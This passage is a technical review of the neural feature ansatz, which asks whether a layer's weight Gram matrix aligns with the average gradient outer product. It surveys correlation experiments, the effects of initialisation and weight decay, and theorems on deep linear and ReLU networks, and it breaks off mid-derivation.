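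Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation can disagree badly. In the hand-built network, $W^\top W$ has the entries $5,3,3,5$ and the AGOP has $1,-1,-1,1$, so their cosine similarity is 0.24. To get the Pearson correlation, we first subtract each matrix's average entry, which is 4 for $W^\top W$ and 0 for the AGOP. Both matrices then have the entries $1,-1,-1,1$, so the correlation is 1, even though the layer most amplifies the input direction that the output ignores. Matrices this small are an extreme case. In a large matrix whose average entry is close to zero, the subtraction changes little and the two scores are nearly equal. Still, comparing scores from different papers requires care.

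Unrelated matrices can also have a high cosine similarity. Two large diagonal matrices whose diagonal entries are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75, because all their nonzero entries are on the diagonal. Tansley and colleagues give a more realistic example, a network with five linear layers, for which their theory predicts a power of $1/5$. The cosine similarity between $W_1^\top W_1$ and the fifth root of the AGOP was 1.000 after training, but it was already 0.915 before training. Taking the fifth root brings the AGOP's eigenvalues closer together, which makes the result look more like the identity matrix. For a wide layer of random weights, $W^\top W$ also looks like the identity matrix.

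A high score is also weak evidence for a particular power. Suppose the AGOP has eigenvalues 100 and 1, and $W^\top W$ has the same eigenvectors with eigenvalues 10 and 1. The correct power is then $1/2$, but the cosine similarity between $W^\top W$ and the AGOP itself is still 0.996, because each matrix's largest eigenvalue dominates the calculation.

### The original correlation tests

Radhakrishnan and colleagues first tested the ansatz on the 121 tabular classification tasks that they also used to compare kernels with networks. For each task they trained a network with five hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons for 500 passes through the data. The median correlation between $W^\top W$ and the AGOP was above 0.85. The range of tasks strengthens this test, because a match that depended on some peculiarity of images would probably not have appeared in so many unrelated tables.

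They also trained narrower networks, with five hidden layers of 64 neurons, on five attributes from the CelebA face photographs and on the house-number task. The correlations were:

| Layer | Smiling | Glasses | Rosy cheeks | Five o'clock shadow | Necktie | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.970 | 0.952 |
| 2 | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.992 | 0.958 | 0.920 | 0.864 |
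| 3 | 0.942 | 0.694 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 0.943 | 0.774 |
| 4 | 0.972 | 0.732 | 0.777 | 0.923 | 0.901 | 0.762 |
| 5 | 0.981 | 0.993 | 0.978 | 0.962 | 0.817 | 0.595 |

The first layer matches closely in every task. Deeper layers are less consistent. In the glasses network, the match falls to 0.69 in the third layer and recovers by the fifth, while in the house-number network it gets steadily worse with depth. Since the ansatz is supposed to hold in every layer, these results count against exact proportionality, at least with $\alpha=1$.

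The first-layer scores may also mostly reflect agreement on a single direction. In a yes-or-no task, one might expect one direction to dominate both matrices. If so, the cosine similarity is roughly the squared dot product of the two top eigenvectors, and a score of 0.998 would mean that these eigenvectors lie within about three degrees of each other. That would be an impressive match for vectors with 27,648 entries, but the score would give almost no information about the remaining eigenvectors.

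As a baseline, Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured the correlation between the trained $W^\top W$ and its value before training. In the image networks it was below 0.01 in the first layer and between 0.14 and 0.43 in the others, so the high scores are not left over from the random starting weights. But this baseline doesn't show how much of the agreement is automatic because $W$ appears on both sides.

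Beaglehole and colleagues tested how much of this similarity depends on the later layers. They trained a network on a sum of products of neighbouring inputs, $x_1x_2+x_2x_3+\dots$, using only the first five inputs. The cosine similarity between $W^\top W$ and the AGOP reached 0.93. When they replaced $K$ in the AGOP's formula, $W^\top K W$, with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, the similarity fell to 0.53. They found the same pattern on CelebA. Much of the similarity therefore remains with random eigenvectors, but the rest depends on how the later layers line up with the weights. This control is better evidence for the ansatz than the raw correlations, though it supports alignment and not strict proportionality.

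### What the starting weights do to the score

The networks in the original tests began with first-layer weights very close to zero, with a standard deviation of $10^{-4}$ for the tables and $10^{-6}$ for the images. By default, the software library PyTorch draws a layer's weights uniformly between $-1/\sqrt d$ and $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For a table with 29 columns, that gives a standard deviation of about 0.1, a thousand times larger than in the tests on tables. The researchers also subtracted the initial weights from the trained ones before computing $W^\top W$.

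To see why this matters, write the trained weights as $W=W_0+\Delta$, where $W_0$ is the random start and $\Delta$ the change during training. Then

$$W^\top W=\Delta^\top\Delta+W_0^\top\Delta+\Delta^\top W_0+W_0^\top W_0 .$$

If the layer has many more neurons than inputs, the last term is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, because the columns of $W_0$ have similar lengths and are nearly perpendicular. Suppose a layer has 64 inputs and the output depends on a single direction $u$, so the AGOP is proportional to $uu^\top$. Suppose also that training contributes $7uu^\top$ and the random start contributes the identity. If we ignore the two mixed terms, the sum has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the AGOP. Subtracting the initial weights raises the similarity to 1 without changing the network.

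Subtracting the initial weights must have had little effect in the first layer of the original networks, because those weights were close to zero. It matters more in the deeper layers, where a high score means that the *change* in the weights, $\Delta$, agrees with the AGOP. This is a weaker claim than saying that the weights $W$ themselves agree with it, because the network uses $W$ to make its predictions.

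Beaglehole and colleagues therefore report two scores, one that includes the initial weights and one that subtracts them on both sides, comparing $\Delta^\top\Delta$ with $\Delta^\top K\Delta$. The score with subtraction was consistently higher. In most of their experiments, the score without subtraction caught up late in training, as the changes in the weights outgrew their random initial values. With large initial weights, however, it stayed low in ordinary training. $W^\top W$ still resembled the identity matrix at the end, and the relevant inputs stood out only faintly in the AGOP. Large initial weights also lead to lazy training, so the ansatz seems to describe networks that learn features, not trained networks in general.

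Radhakrishnan and colleagues found a similar dependence when they varied the set-up on the 121 tables. In networks with one hidden layer, reducing the standard deviation of the starting weights from $10^{-1}$ to $10^{-8}$ gave higher correlations. In networks with five hidden layers, narrower ones gave higher correlations. With PyTorch's default starting weights, 64 neurons per layer, a different optimiser and four other activation functions, the median correlation in each layer was above 0.65. All of these correlations were calculated after subtracting the initial weights, so the subtraction doesn't fully remove their influence. The 0.85 correlation comes from conditions that favour the ansatz, and networks trained with ordinary settings may well have lower correlations.

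### Does the AGOP cause anything?

Radhakrishnan and colleagues present the AGOP as the mechanism by which networks learn features, but the correlations don't establish this. Gradient descent never computes an AGOP. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, while the AGOP contains only gradients of the output with respect to the inputs. The labels appear in neither the AGOP nor the matrix formed from the weights, and influence both only through training. Training can therefore make the two matrices similar without one having produced the other.

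A high correlation between $W^\top W$ and the AGOP also doesn't rule out other candidates. Boix-Adsera and colleagues derived a different formula from the condition that training has stopped. In networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), their formula generally matched $W^\top W$ more closely than the AGOP did. Belkin makes a more modest claim in UC San Diego's account of the *Science* paper, saying that the mechanism explains "at least some of" how networks pay attention selectively.

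The glasses experiment comes closer to testing a cause, because the researchers intervened on the weights. When they froze the first layer at its random values, the network did worse on new photographs, so learned first-layer weights help. But they may help for some reason other than matching the AGOP. To test that, one would have to push the weights away from the AGOP while keeping the rest of the training the same.

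### Tests that change the inputs

In other experiments in the 2022 preprint, the researchers changed the images instead. In several, they planted a feature in the data so that they knew in advance what the network could use. In one, they joined each CIFAR-10 photograph to a handwritten digit from MNIST, with a particular digit for each class of object, so a network could classify the 50,000 training images from either half. The diagonal of the feature matrix showed that the network relied on the digit and largely ignored the photograph. Researchers call this preference for the easier of two sufficient patterns *simplicity bias*.

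A bright diagonal may also have another explanation. When gradient descent updates a first-layer weight, the step is proportional to the input value that the weight multiplies. Pixels that are often bright, such as those in a digit's strokes, can therefore gain weight partly because they are bright. A picture of $W^\top W$ alone doesn't show how much of the diagonal's brightness comes from this effect and how much comes from the pixels' influence on the output.

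The experiment with aeroplanes and trucks adds evidence about timing. The planted star filled a patch 8 pixels high and 7 wide in a 96-by-96-pixel image, and was yellow for trucks and black for aeroplanes. There were 500 aeroplanes and only 53 trucks, so a network could be right about 90% of the time by always answering "aeroplane". Accuracy on new images rose just as the first layer shifted its weight onto the star, which makes it more likely that the network had learned to use the star. But the later layers were also changing, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the first.

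The photographs in the lipstick experiment had no planted feature, and replacing the eyes hurt accuracy far more than replacing the lips. The small effect of replacing the lips is the more surprising result, since it removed everything the mouth could reveal about lipstick. Presumably people who wear lipstick in these photographs often wear eye make-up too. A kernel machine that reweights its inputs using its own AGOP relied on the eyes even more heavily. Replacing the eyes lowered its accuracy by 39.06 percentage points, while replacing the lips lowered it by 6.02. This reliance on the eyes therefore probably comes from the photographs and not from something peculiar to neural networks.

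One weakness of the test is that the edited faces are unlike any in the training set, and one edit may disrupt the picture more than the other. Swapping an equally large but supposedly irrelevant area, such as the forehead, would show how much accuracy falls just because the picture looks odd.

Tansley and colleagues show that a model's AGOP is also a poor guide to its accuracy. Adding a large constant to a perfect model makes its predictions wrong but leaves its AGOP unchanged. A model can also be accurate with the wrong AGOP. If the target is $0.1\cos(100x_1)+x_2$ and the model is $x_2$, the model's error never exceeds 0.1, but its mean squared slope in $x_1$ is zero, while the target's is about 50.

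### Retraining on two per cent of the pixels

If a network needs only a few pixels, it should be possible to discard the others. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on CelebA tasks, kept the 2% of pixels with the highest values on the diagonal of the first layer's $W^\top W$, and masked the rest. They then trained new networks of the same design on the masked images, from fresh random weights, and found that the masking could improve performance. They connect this to the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, the idea that a large network contains a much smaller one that could have learned the task equally well on its own.

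They repeated the test with kernel machines, choosing the pixels from the AGOP:

| Task | Pixels kept | Accuracy with all pixels | Accuracy after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 1.42% | 90.92% | 94.06% |
| Moustache | 1.66% | 88.15% | 91.32% |
| Goatee | 3.40% | 89.40% | 91.19% |
| Eyebrows | 1.44% | 74.36% | 78.11% |
| Rosy cheeks | 2.43% | 86.66% | 88.72% |
| Smiling | 1.76% | 89.62% | 91.24% |

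The new networks took only the choice of pixels from the old ones, so the pixels selected using the diagonal must contain enough information for the task. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are very similar, so a slightly different 2% might work as well. A natural comparison would be the 2% of pixels whose brightness varies most between photographs, which one can find without training a network.

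The masking and swapping tests are better evidence of how well these matrices indicate what the function uses than of whether the weights satisfy the ansatz. The tests depend only on the diagonal, a tiny fraction of the matrix's entries, and often only on which diagonal entries are largest. A network could therefore pass them even if the ansatz were false, because the diagonals of $W^\top W$ and the AGOP could have their largest entries at the same pixels even if the matrices had quite different eigenvectors, or eigenvalues not related by a single power.

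## Why gradient descent aligns weights with gradients

Gradient descent never computes an AGOP, so if a layer's $W^\top W$ comes to resemble one, the cause must be something that the AGOP and the weight updates share. Both depend on the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's weighted sums.

### Where the later layers enter

Let $x_i$ be the layer's input at data point $i$, $z_i=Wx_i$ its weighted sums, and $g_i$ the gradient of the output with respect to $z_i$. Since $\nabla f(x_i)=W^\top g_i$, averaging the outer products gives the identity $A=W^\top KW$ introduced above, with

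$$K=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i\,g_i^\top .$$

The matrix $K$ is the covariance of the gradients just after the layer, computed without subtracting the mean. It has one row and one column per neuron and shows which combinations of neurons affect the output most. The matrix $WW^\top$ has the same shape and shows which combinations the layer's weights amplify most. Whether $W^\top W$ matches $W^\top KW$ therefore depends on how $K$ relates to $WW^\top$.

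Nyström (2026), in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, makes this exact. Two symmetric matrices have a common set of eigenvectors exactly when multiplying them in either order gives the same result. For the AGOP and $W^\top W$, the two orders differ by

$$A\,W^\top W-W^\top W A=W^\top\big(K\,WW^\top-WW^\top K\big)W .$$

So if $K$ and $WW^\top$ share eigenvectors, the AGOP and $W^\top W$ do too. The converse can fail, because the outer factors of $W$ shrink the mismatch in directions where $W$ is small. Nyström trained networks with two, four and six hidden layers until the error had fallen a thousandfold, then measured the mismatch in the first layer with a normalised score that is zero when the eigenvectors agree. The score was between 0.06 and 0.08 for $K$ and $WW^\top$, but only about 0.02 for the AGOP and $W^\top W$. The AGOP and $W^\top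 W$, which researchers usually compare, can therefore look better aligned than $K$ and $WW^\top$. Sharing eigenvectors is also a weaker property than the ansatz, which requires the eigenvalues to match up to a power as well.

In the network that Beaglehole and colleagues trained on products of neighbouring inputs, $K$ was far from the identity. The standard deviation of its eigenvalues was 5.9 times their mean, so the output depended mostly on a few combinations of the 128 neurons. Randomising $K$'s eigenvectors lowered the similarity in this network from 0.93 to 0.53. The effect was larger in the glasses task, where they compared only the diagonals and used Pearson correlation, which fell from 0.91 to 0.04.

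### Why the weight changes align

The alignment could arise because the weights adapt to $K$ or because $K$ adapts to the weights. Beaglehole and colleagues tested the second possibility by comparing the change in the gradients $g_i$ with the initial weights. That correlation fell during training, so it can't drive the alignment. They therefore focused on $\Delta$, the change in the weights since the start of training. Their *centred correlation* subtracts the initial weights before computing the score, so it compares $\Delta^\top\Delta$ with $\Delta^\top K\Delta$.

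A short calculation shows why it tends to be high early on. Let $r_i=y_i-f(x_i)$ be the error at data point $i$. With squared loss, gradient descent moves the weights in the direction $\sum_i r_i\,g_i x_i^\top$. After a short training time $t$, then, $\Delta\approx t\sum_i r_i\,g_i x_i^\top$, and

$$\Delta^\top\Delta\approx t^2\sum_{i,j}r_ir_j\,G_{ij}\,x_ix_j^\top,\qquad G_{ij}=g_i\cdot g_j .$$

To get $\Delta^\top K\Delta$, we replace $g_i\cdot g_j$ with $g_i^\top Kg_j$. Since $K$ is itself an average of the matrices $g_kg_k^\top$, this equals $\frac1n\sum_k(g_i\cdot g_k)(g_k\cdot g_j)$, which is an entry of $G^2$ divided by $n$:

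$$\Delta^\top K\Delta\approx \frac{t^2}{n}\sum_{i,j}r_ir_j\,(G^2)_{ij}\,x_ix_j^\top .$$

The two expressions contain the same inputs and errors. Apart from a constant, they differ only in that one has $G$ where the other has $G^2$, which has the same eigenvectors. If one eigenvalue of $G$ is much larger than the rest, $G^2$ is nearly proportional to $G$, so the two expressions nearly match.

In a wide network, one eigenvalue of $G$ often dominates. Take one hidden layer of ReLU neurons with random weights and output weights $a_k$. The entry of $g_i$ for neuron $k$ is $a_k$ if the neuron is active at $x_i$ and zero otherwise, so $G_{ij}$ is the sum of $a_k^2$ over the neurons active at both points. About half the neurons are active at any one point. Random points in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so about a quarter of the neurons are active at both of any two points. In units of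 $\frac14\sum_k a_k^2$, $G$ therefore has entries of about 2 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else. With 1,000 data points, this idealised matrix has one eigenvalue of 1,001, whose eigenvector has equal entries, and 999 eigenvalues of 1.

If we keep only the large eigenvalue, every $G_{ij}$ is the same, and both sums become proportional to $qq^\top$, where $q=\sum_i r_ix_i$. If the network's output starts at zero, $r_i$ is the label $y_i$. For the glasses task with labels $+1$ and $-1$, $q$ is then the sum of the photographs with glasses minus the sum of those without.

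### What the theorem covers

Beaglehole and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem for networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They prove that at the start of training, the second time derivatives of $\Delta^\top\Delta$ and $\Delta^\top K\Delta$ have a cosine similarity that tends to 1. These are the first derivatives that aren't zero, since both matrices grow like $t^2$. The assumptions are:

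- The inputs lie uniformly on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and $d$ tends to infinity.
- The layer is infinitely wide, though not necessarily lazy.
- The number of examples grows somewhat faster than $d$ but more slowly than $d^2$.
- The network's output is zero at the start.
- The labels are rarely very large, and the target has a linear part, meaning that the average of $y\,x$ over the data isn't close to zero.
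- The similarity $g_i\cdot g_j$ is a smooth function of the angle between the inputs, and isn't zero for perpendicular ones.

The theorem describes only the first instant of training. Two of its assumptions also exclude the network and target of the 0.93 experiment. The network used ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, so $g_i\cdot g_j$ changes infinitely steeply as two inputs come together. The target, $x_1x_2+x_2x_3+\dots$, has no linear part. Flipping the sign of every coordinate of $x$ leaves $y$ unchanged, so the average of $y\,x$ is zero and $q$ contains only sampling noise. The theorem makes early alignment plausible for a broad class of problems, but the evidence that alignment lasts and captures useful features comes from experiments. These found a high centred correlation early in training in fully connected networks on six image collections, in the convolutional network VGG-11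 and in a small language model trained on Shakespeare.

Early alignment isn't guaranteed for all data, either. The researchers constructed a data set to prevent it in a network whose neurons square their weighted sums instead of applying ReLU. The average slope of a square is zero, so perpendicular inputs have unrelated gradients and $G$ loses its one dominant eigenvalue. A small group of examples had label 1 and strongly correlated inputs, while the rest had labels close to 0 and inputs chosen to cancel the first group's pattern in $\Delta^\top K\Delta$ but not in $\Delta^\top\Delta$. The correlation between the two second derivatives fell as the first group's share shrank, closely following a prediction from random matrix theory. The number of examples, the number of inputs and the width were all 1,024 in this test.

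### Making one layer learn faster

If alignment comes from the weight changes, making those changes large compared with the initial weights should strengthen it. Starting from smaller weights is one way to do that. Beaglehole and colleagues tried another, which they call Speed Limited Optimization:

$$W_\ell\leftarrow W_\ell-\eta\,C_\ell\,\frac{\nabla_{W_\ell}L}{\|\nabla_{W_\ell}L\|}.$$

Dividing by the gradient's length makes layer $\ell$ move a distance $\eta C_\ell$ at every step, however small its gradient is. If $C_\ell$ is large, the layer soon moves so far that its initial weights hardly matter. In practice, the denominator also included a small constant so that the steps would shrink as the network approached a minimum.

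For the sum of neighbouring products, they set $C$ to 500 in the first layer and 0.002 in the two later layers. The correlation between $W^\top W$ and the AGOP then came close to 1 whatever the size of the initial weights. Both matrices also became more similar to the EGOP of the true target, even with large initial weights. In a network with three hidden layers, they used the method adaptively, setting $C=20$ at each step for the layer with the lowest correlation and $C=1/20$ for the others. Every layer finished with the same high correlation, which was higher than any layer reached in ordinary training, and the error on new data was lower.

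These results support the idea that movement away from the initial weights drives the alignment. They don't show that alignment itself improves predictions, because the method also changes how much each layer learns. Beaglehole and colleagues suggest that the method may also succeed because $K$ changes slowly when the later layers hardly move, which gives the first layer a nearly fixed target to align with.

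### The same function with different weights

An account of alignment also has to deal with the fact that different weights can compute the same function. For example, we can triple the weights going into a ReLU neuron and divide its output weight by three, which rewrites $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ as $\frac13\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. The AGOP at the input stays the same because it depends only on the function, but $W^\top W$ changes from $\mathrm{diag}(1,1)$ to $\mathrm{diag}(9,1)$. Nyström shows that for some networks with two neurons, a suitable rescaling gives $W^\top W$ exactly the same eigenvectors as the AGOP without any training.

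So the ansatz can hold only if training controls how a network divides its slope between layers. In linear networks, we can work out exactly how gradient flow does this.

### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network computes $f(x)=W_L\cdots W_2W_1x$, with no ReLU between layers. It can represent only linear functions, but gradient descent still has to distribute the function over $L$ layers. The Jacobian is $J=W_L\cdots W_1$ at every data point, so the AGOP is $J^\top J$.

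Two neighbouring layers are *balanced* if

$$W_\ell W_\ell^\top=W_{\ell+1}^\top W_{\ell+1}.$$

The left side records how strongly layer $\ell$ produces each combination of its neurons, and the right side how strongly the next layer amplifies it. If the layers are balanced at the start, gradient flow keeps them balanced, a result that Tansley and colleagues take from earlier work by Arora, Cohen and Hazan. To see why, let $E$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $J$. By the chain rule, gradient flow changes layer $\ell$ at the rate

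$$\dot W_\ell=-(W_L\cdots W_{\ell+1})^\top E\,(W_{\ell-1}\cdots W_1)^\top .$$

Multiplying this by $W_\ell^\top$ on the right gives

$$\dot W_\ell W_\ell^\top=-(W_L\cdots W_{\ell+1})^\top E\,(W_\ell\cdots W_1)^\top .$$

Multiplying the corresponding formula for $\dot W_{\ell+1}$ by $W_{\ell+1}^\top$ on the left gives the same matrix. Adding each product to its transpose shows that $W_\ell W_\ell^\top$ and $W_{\ell+1}^\top W_{\ell+1}$ change at the same rate, so their difference is constant.

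With balanced layers, the ansatz follows by substitution. For two layers,

$$A=W_1^\top(W_2^\top W_2)W_1=W_1^\top(W_1W_1^\top)W_1=(W_1^\top W_1)^2 .$$

For three layers, we start from the inside and replace $W_3^\top W_3$ with $W_2W_2^\top$:

$$A=W_1^\top W_2^\top(W_2W_2^\top)W_2W_1=W_1^\top(W_2^\top W_2)^2W_1=W_1^\top(W_1W_1^\top)^2W_1=(W_1^\top W_1)^3 .$$

Each further layer raises the power by one. Tansley and colleagues therefore obtain, for $L$ layers and at every moment of training,

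$$W_1^\top W_1=A^{1/L}.$$

The same substitutions give $K=(W_1W_1^\top)^{L-1}$ for the first layer. $K$ and $W_1W_1^\top$ have the same eigenvectors, so their alignment is exact here, although it is only approximate in nonlinear networks.

A network with one weight per layer shows where the exponent on the AGOP comes from. With two layers, $f(x)=w_2w_1x$, and balance means $w_1^2=w_2^2$. If the slope is 64, each weight has size 8, so $W_1^\top W_1$ is $8^2=64$. The AGOP is $64^2=4096$, whose square root is also 64. With three layers, the same function needs less amplification in each layer. Each weight has size 4, because $4^3=64$, so $W_1^\top W_1$ is 16, the cube root of 4096.

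$W_1^\top W_1$ therefore separates important directions from unimportant ones less sharply in deeper networks. If a function has slope 64 in one direction and slope 1 in another, the ratio of the corresponding eigenvalues is 64 in a balanced network with two layers, 16 with three and 4 with six.

### How weight decay removes imbalance

Random initial weights are almost never balanced. Balance is especially hard to satisfy in a network with a single output, because the last layer has only one row. $W_L^\top W_L$ then has rank one, and balance forces every earlier layer to have rank one as well. Without weight decay, gradient flow preserves the initial imbalance. This matters little if the initial weights are tiny, because the imbalance stays tiny while the weights grow. This is another reason why small initial weights favour the ansatz.

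Weight decay removes the imbalance. It adds $-\lambda W_\ell$ to the rate at which each layer changes. For one weight per layer, this gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(w_1^2-w_2^2\big)=-2\lambda\big(w_1^2-w_2^2\big),$$

because the contributions from the loss cancel as before. The imbalance therefore shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2\lambda t}$, and the same holds for the matrices. Tansley and colleagues use this to prove that the difference between $A$ and $(W_1^\top W_1)^L$ also shrinks at least as fast as a constant times $e^{-2\lambda t}$. For the difference between $A^{1/L}$ and $W_1^\top W_1$, they can guarantee only the slower rate $e^{-2\lambda t/L}$. In their experiments, deeper networks did align more slowly. The theorem bounds the absolute difference, so it is uninformative if the weight decay is strong enough to drive all the weights to zero.

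The process can be slow. With $\lambda=0.01$, the imbalance halves every 35 units of training time (the step size multiplied by the number of steps). In one set of runs, Tansley and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples. With a step size of $10^{-4}$, 60,000 passes through 2,048 examples in batches of 64 amount to 192 units, which would reduce the imbalance to about 2% of its initial value. Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, sped up the alignment. With their momentum setting of 0.9, steps in a steady direction become about ten times as long, so the same number of steps covers about ten times the training time.

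These tests measured how well the ansatz held in the linear layers of a network, which were followed by a single ReLU layer so that the network could fit a nonlinear target. With balanced starting weights, the power of the AGOP that best matched $W_1^\top W_1$ was $1/L$, whatever the weight decay. With PyTorch's default starting weights, which are unbalanced, the best power was also $1/L$ as long as the weight decay was strong enough.

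The proof doesn't apply to networks with a nonlinear function in every layer. In a ReLU network without biases (constants added to the weighted sums), gradient flow preserves only one number per neuron, the difference between the squared lengths of its incoming and outgoing weights, rather than the whole matrix. Exceptions are therefore possible, such as the small ReLU network that Tansley and colleagues constructed.

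### Many exact fits and one set of directions

For ReLU networks, then, one has to follow the path of training itself. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, do this for a target so simple that every step can be controlled: $y=\beta\,\theta\cdot x$, where $\theta$ is a direction of length 1 and $\beta>0$. The inputs are standard Gaussian. The network has one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU neurons without biases,

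$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x),$$

and SGD trains both layers at once, using one example per step and no weight decay.

A pair of opposite neurons can represent a linear function, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)=t$. With only two neurons, an exact fit forces one to point along $\theta$ and the other along $-\theta$. With four, there is much more freedom. Take the target $2x_1$ with two inputs, and drop the factor $1/\sqrt m$. One pair of neurons can represent $x_1+cx_2$ and another $x_1-cx_2$. Their sum is $2x_1$ for any number $c$, so there are infinitely many exact fits. The two matrices are

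$$W^\top W=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4c^2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The AGOP is the same for every $c$, because the function is the same. If $c=0$, all four neurons point along the first input and $W^\top W$ equals the AGOP. If $c=10$, the layer puts a hundred times as much squared weight on $x_2$ as on $x_1$, even though $x_2$ has no effect on the output. The network still makes no errors, so every weight gradient is zero and gradient descent would not change the weights.

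Tsikouras and colleagues prove that SGD from sufficiently small weights ends up near the aligned solutions at every width. With high probability, every neuron turns to within a small angle of $\theta$ or $-\theta$, depending on the sign of its output weight, and stays there while the network learns the target. For an accuracy parameter $\varepsilon$, the final error is at most a constant times $\beta\varepsilon$, and the angles are at most a constant times $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The result assumes that between a quarter and three quarters of the neurons start with positive output weights and the rest with negative ones, and that no neuron initially points too directly away from its target direction.

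### Turning first, growing later

In the first phase, the weights are so small that the output is close to zero, and the error on each example is roughly the label. The average update to $w_j$ is then proportional to $a_j$ times the average of $(\theta\cdot x)\,x$ over all inputs, with those that don't activate the neuron counted as zero. This average is $\frac12\theta$ wherever the neuron points. The inputs $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely and give the same value of $(\theta\cdot x)\,x$, and exactly one of them activates the neuron, so the average is half of what it would be if every input activated the neuron.

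So the target pulls every neuron in the same direction, or in the opposite one if $a_j$ is negative. Let $a$ be the size of a neuron's output weight and $b$ the component of its incoming weights along its target direction. At each step, approximately,

$$a\leftarrow a+\tfrac{\tau}{2}\,b,\qquad b\leftarrow b+\tfrac{\tau}{2}\,a,$$

where $\tau$ is a rescaled step size. The sum $a+b$ grows by a factor of $1+\tau/2$ at each step, and the difference $a-b$ shrinks by a factor of $1-\tau/2$. The two therefore become equal, much as weight decay balances the layers of a linear network. The pull has no component perpendicular to $\theta$, so the perpendicular part of the incoming weights hardly changes.

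For example, suppose a neuron starts perpendicular to $\theta$, with an output weight of 0.001 and incoming weights of length 0.001. By the time $a+b$ has grown two hundredfold, $a$ and $b$ are both about 0.1. The neuron now points within 0.6 degrees of its target direction, because its component along $\theta$ has grown while the perpendicular part is still about 0.001. The condition on the starting directions is needed because a neuron with $b=-a$ would have no growing part.

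In the second phase, the neurons grow until the network fits the target. Let $P$ be the total strength of the neurons with one sign, where each neuron's strength is $|a_j|\,\|w_j\|/\sqrt m$. $P$ grows logistically, at a rate proportional to $P(\beta-P)$, so its growth speeds up at first and then slows as $P$ levels off near $\beta$. The hard part of the proof is showing that this growth doesn't undo the alignment. Neurons near the same direction stabilise one another on average, while those near opposite directions barely interact because they respond to almost entirely different inputs. Once $P$ passes $\beta/2$, the force holding the neurons in place weakens and may even reverse slightly, but the network finishes fitting the target before they can drift far.

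In an experiment with 1,000 neurons, two inputs and $\beta=1$, the neurons also aligned with their target directions before the loss fell below $10^{-6}$. At every check from step 4,340 on, each neuron was within 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) of its target direction. The loss fell below $10^{-6}$ at step 6,440.

The initial weights also determine each neuron's final share of the total strength. Tsikouras and colleagues prove that, among neurons of the same sign, this share is nearly proportional to the square of the neuron's initial $a+b$. If two neurons start with equal size, one at 60 degrees to its target direction and the other at 90 degrees, the first neuron's $a+b$ is 1.5 times the second's, so it ends up with about 2.25 times the strength. In 60 runs with 20 inputs and 4, 16 or 64 neurons, the logarithms of the predicted and observed shares had a correlation of at least 0.948 at each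 width.

### The path decides the representation

When all the neurons lie near $\pm\theta$, $W^\top W$ and the AGOP are both close to multiples of $\theta\theta^\top$, so the ansatz holds approximately. The theorem can't determine which power is correct, because every power fits equally well when there is only one relevant direction. But it does show that the alignment need not follow from the function the network has learned. Every exact fit computes the same function and has the same AGOP, but many have a quite different $W^\top W$. With no weight decay to favour one exact fit over another, the preference for aligned neurons must come from the path that training takes from small weights.

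Weight decay would favour aligned fits too. Tsikouras and colleagues show that the exact fits with the smallest total squared weight are all aligned. In the example with four neurons, the squares of all the weights add up to $8+4c^2$, which is smallest at $c=0$. Small initial weights and weight decay therefore favour the same directions for different reasons, and if a network were trained with both, we couldn't tell which one was responsible for the alignment.

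The size of the initial weights seems essential. Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, had already studied the same target with exactly two neurons, where alignment is the only way to fit it. They proved that gradient descent converges from moderately small random weights, provided the two output weights start with opposite signs. In their experiment with four neurons, no single neuron aligned with the target, but the neurons with positive output weights summed to the target direction and those with negative output weights summed to its opposite. The run appears to have used initial weights of ordinary size. If so, it is consistent with the later theorem and suggests that networks with ordinary starting weights can learn the right function without aligning their neurons.

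The theorem requires very small initial weights and step sizes. Halving the guaranteed error requires making each neuron's initial strength 16 times smaller and the step size at least 8 times smaller. The guarantee covers only a finite training time. The target is linear, so ordinary least squares would find it directly. Tsikouras and colleagues leave larger initial weights and richer targets as open problems. For deep nonlinear networks, *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) also starts from small weights and uses an expansion that treats the layers one at a time.

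## What must hold when training stops, and where the ansatz fails

Following training step by step is feasible for linear networks and very simple targets, but too hard for deep nonlinear networks. The end of training is easier to analyse. Once the weights stop changing, the gradient of the training objective must be zero, and with weight decay this gives an exact formula for $W^\top W$. Boix-Adsera and colleagues call this result the Features at Convergence Theorem, or FACT.

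### From a zero gradient to a formula

Take any layer with weights $W$. Let $h_i$ be the layer's input at data point $i$, $z_i=Wh_i$ its weighted sums, and $\ell_i$ the loss on that data point. As a function of $W$, the training objective is the average loss plus weight decay,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_i+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|^2,$$

where $\|W\|^2$ is the sum of the layer's squared weights. The loss depends on $W$ only through $z_i$. If $s_i$ is the gradient of $\ell_i$ with respect to $z_i$, the gradient of $\ell_i$ with respect to $W$ is $s_ih_i^\top$, because each weight multiplies one entry of $h_i$ and adds the result to one entry of $z_i$. Setting the gradient of the whole objective to zero gives

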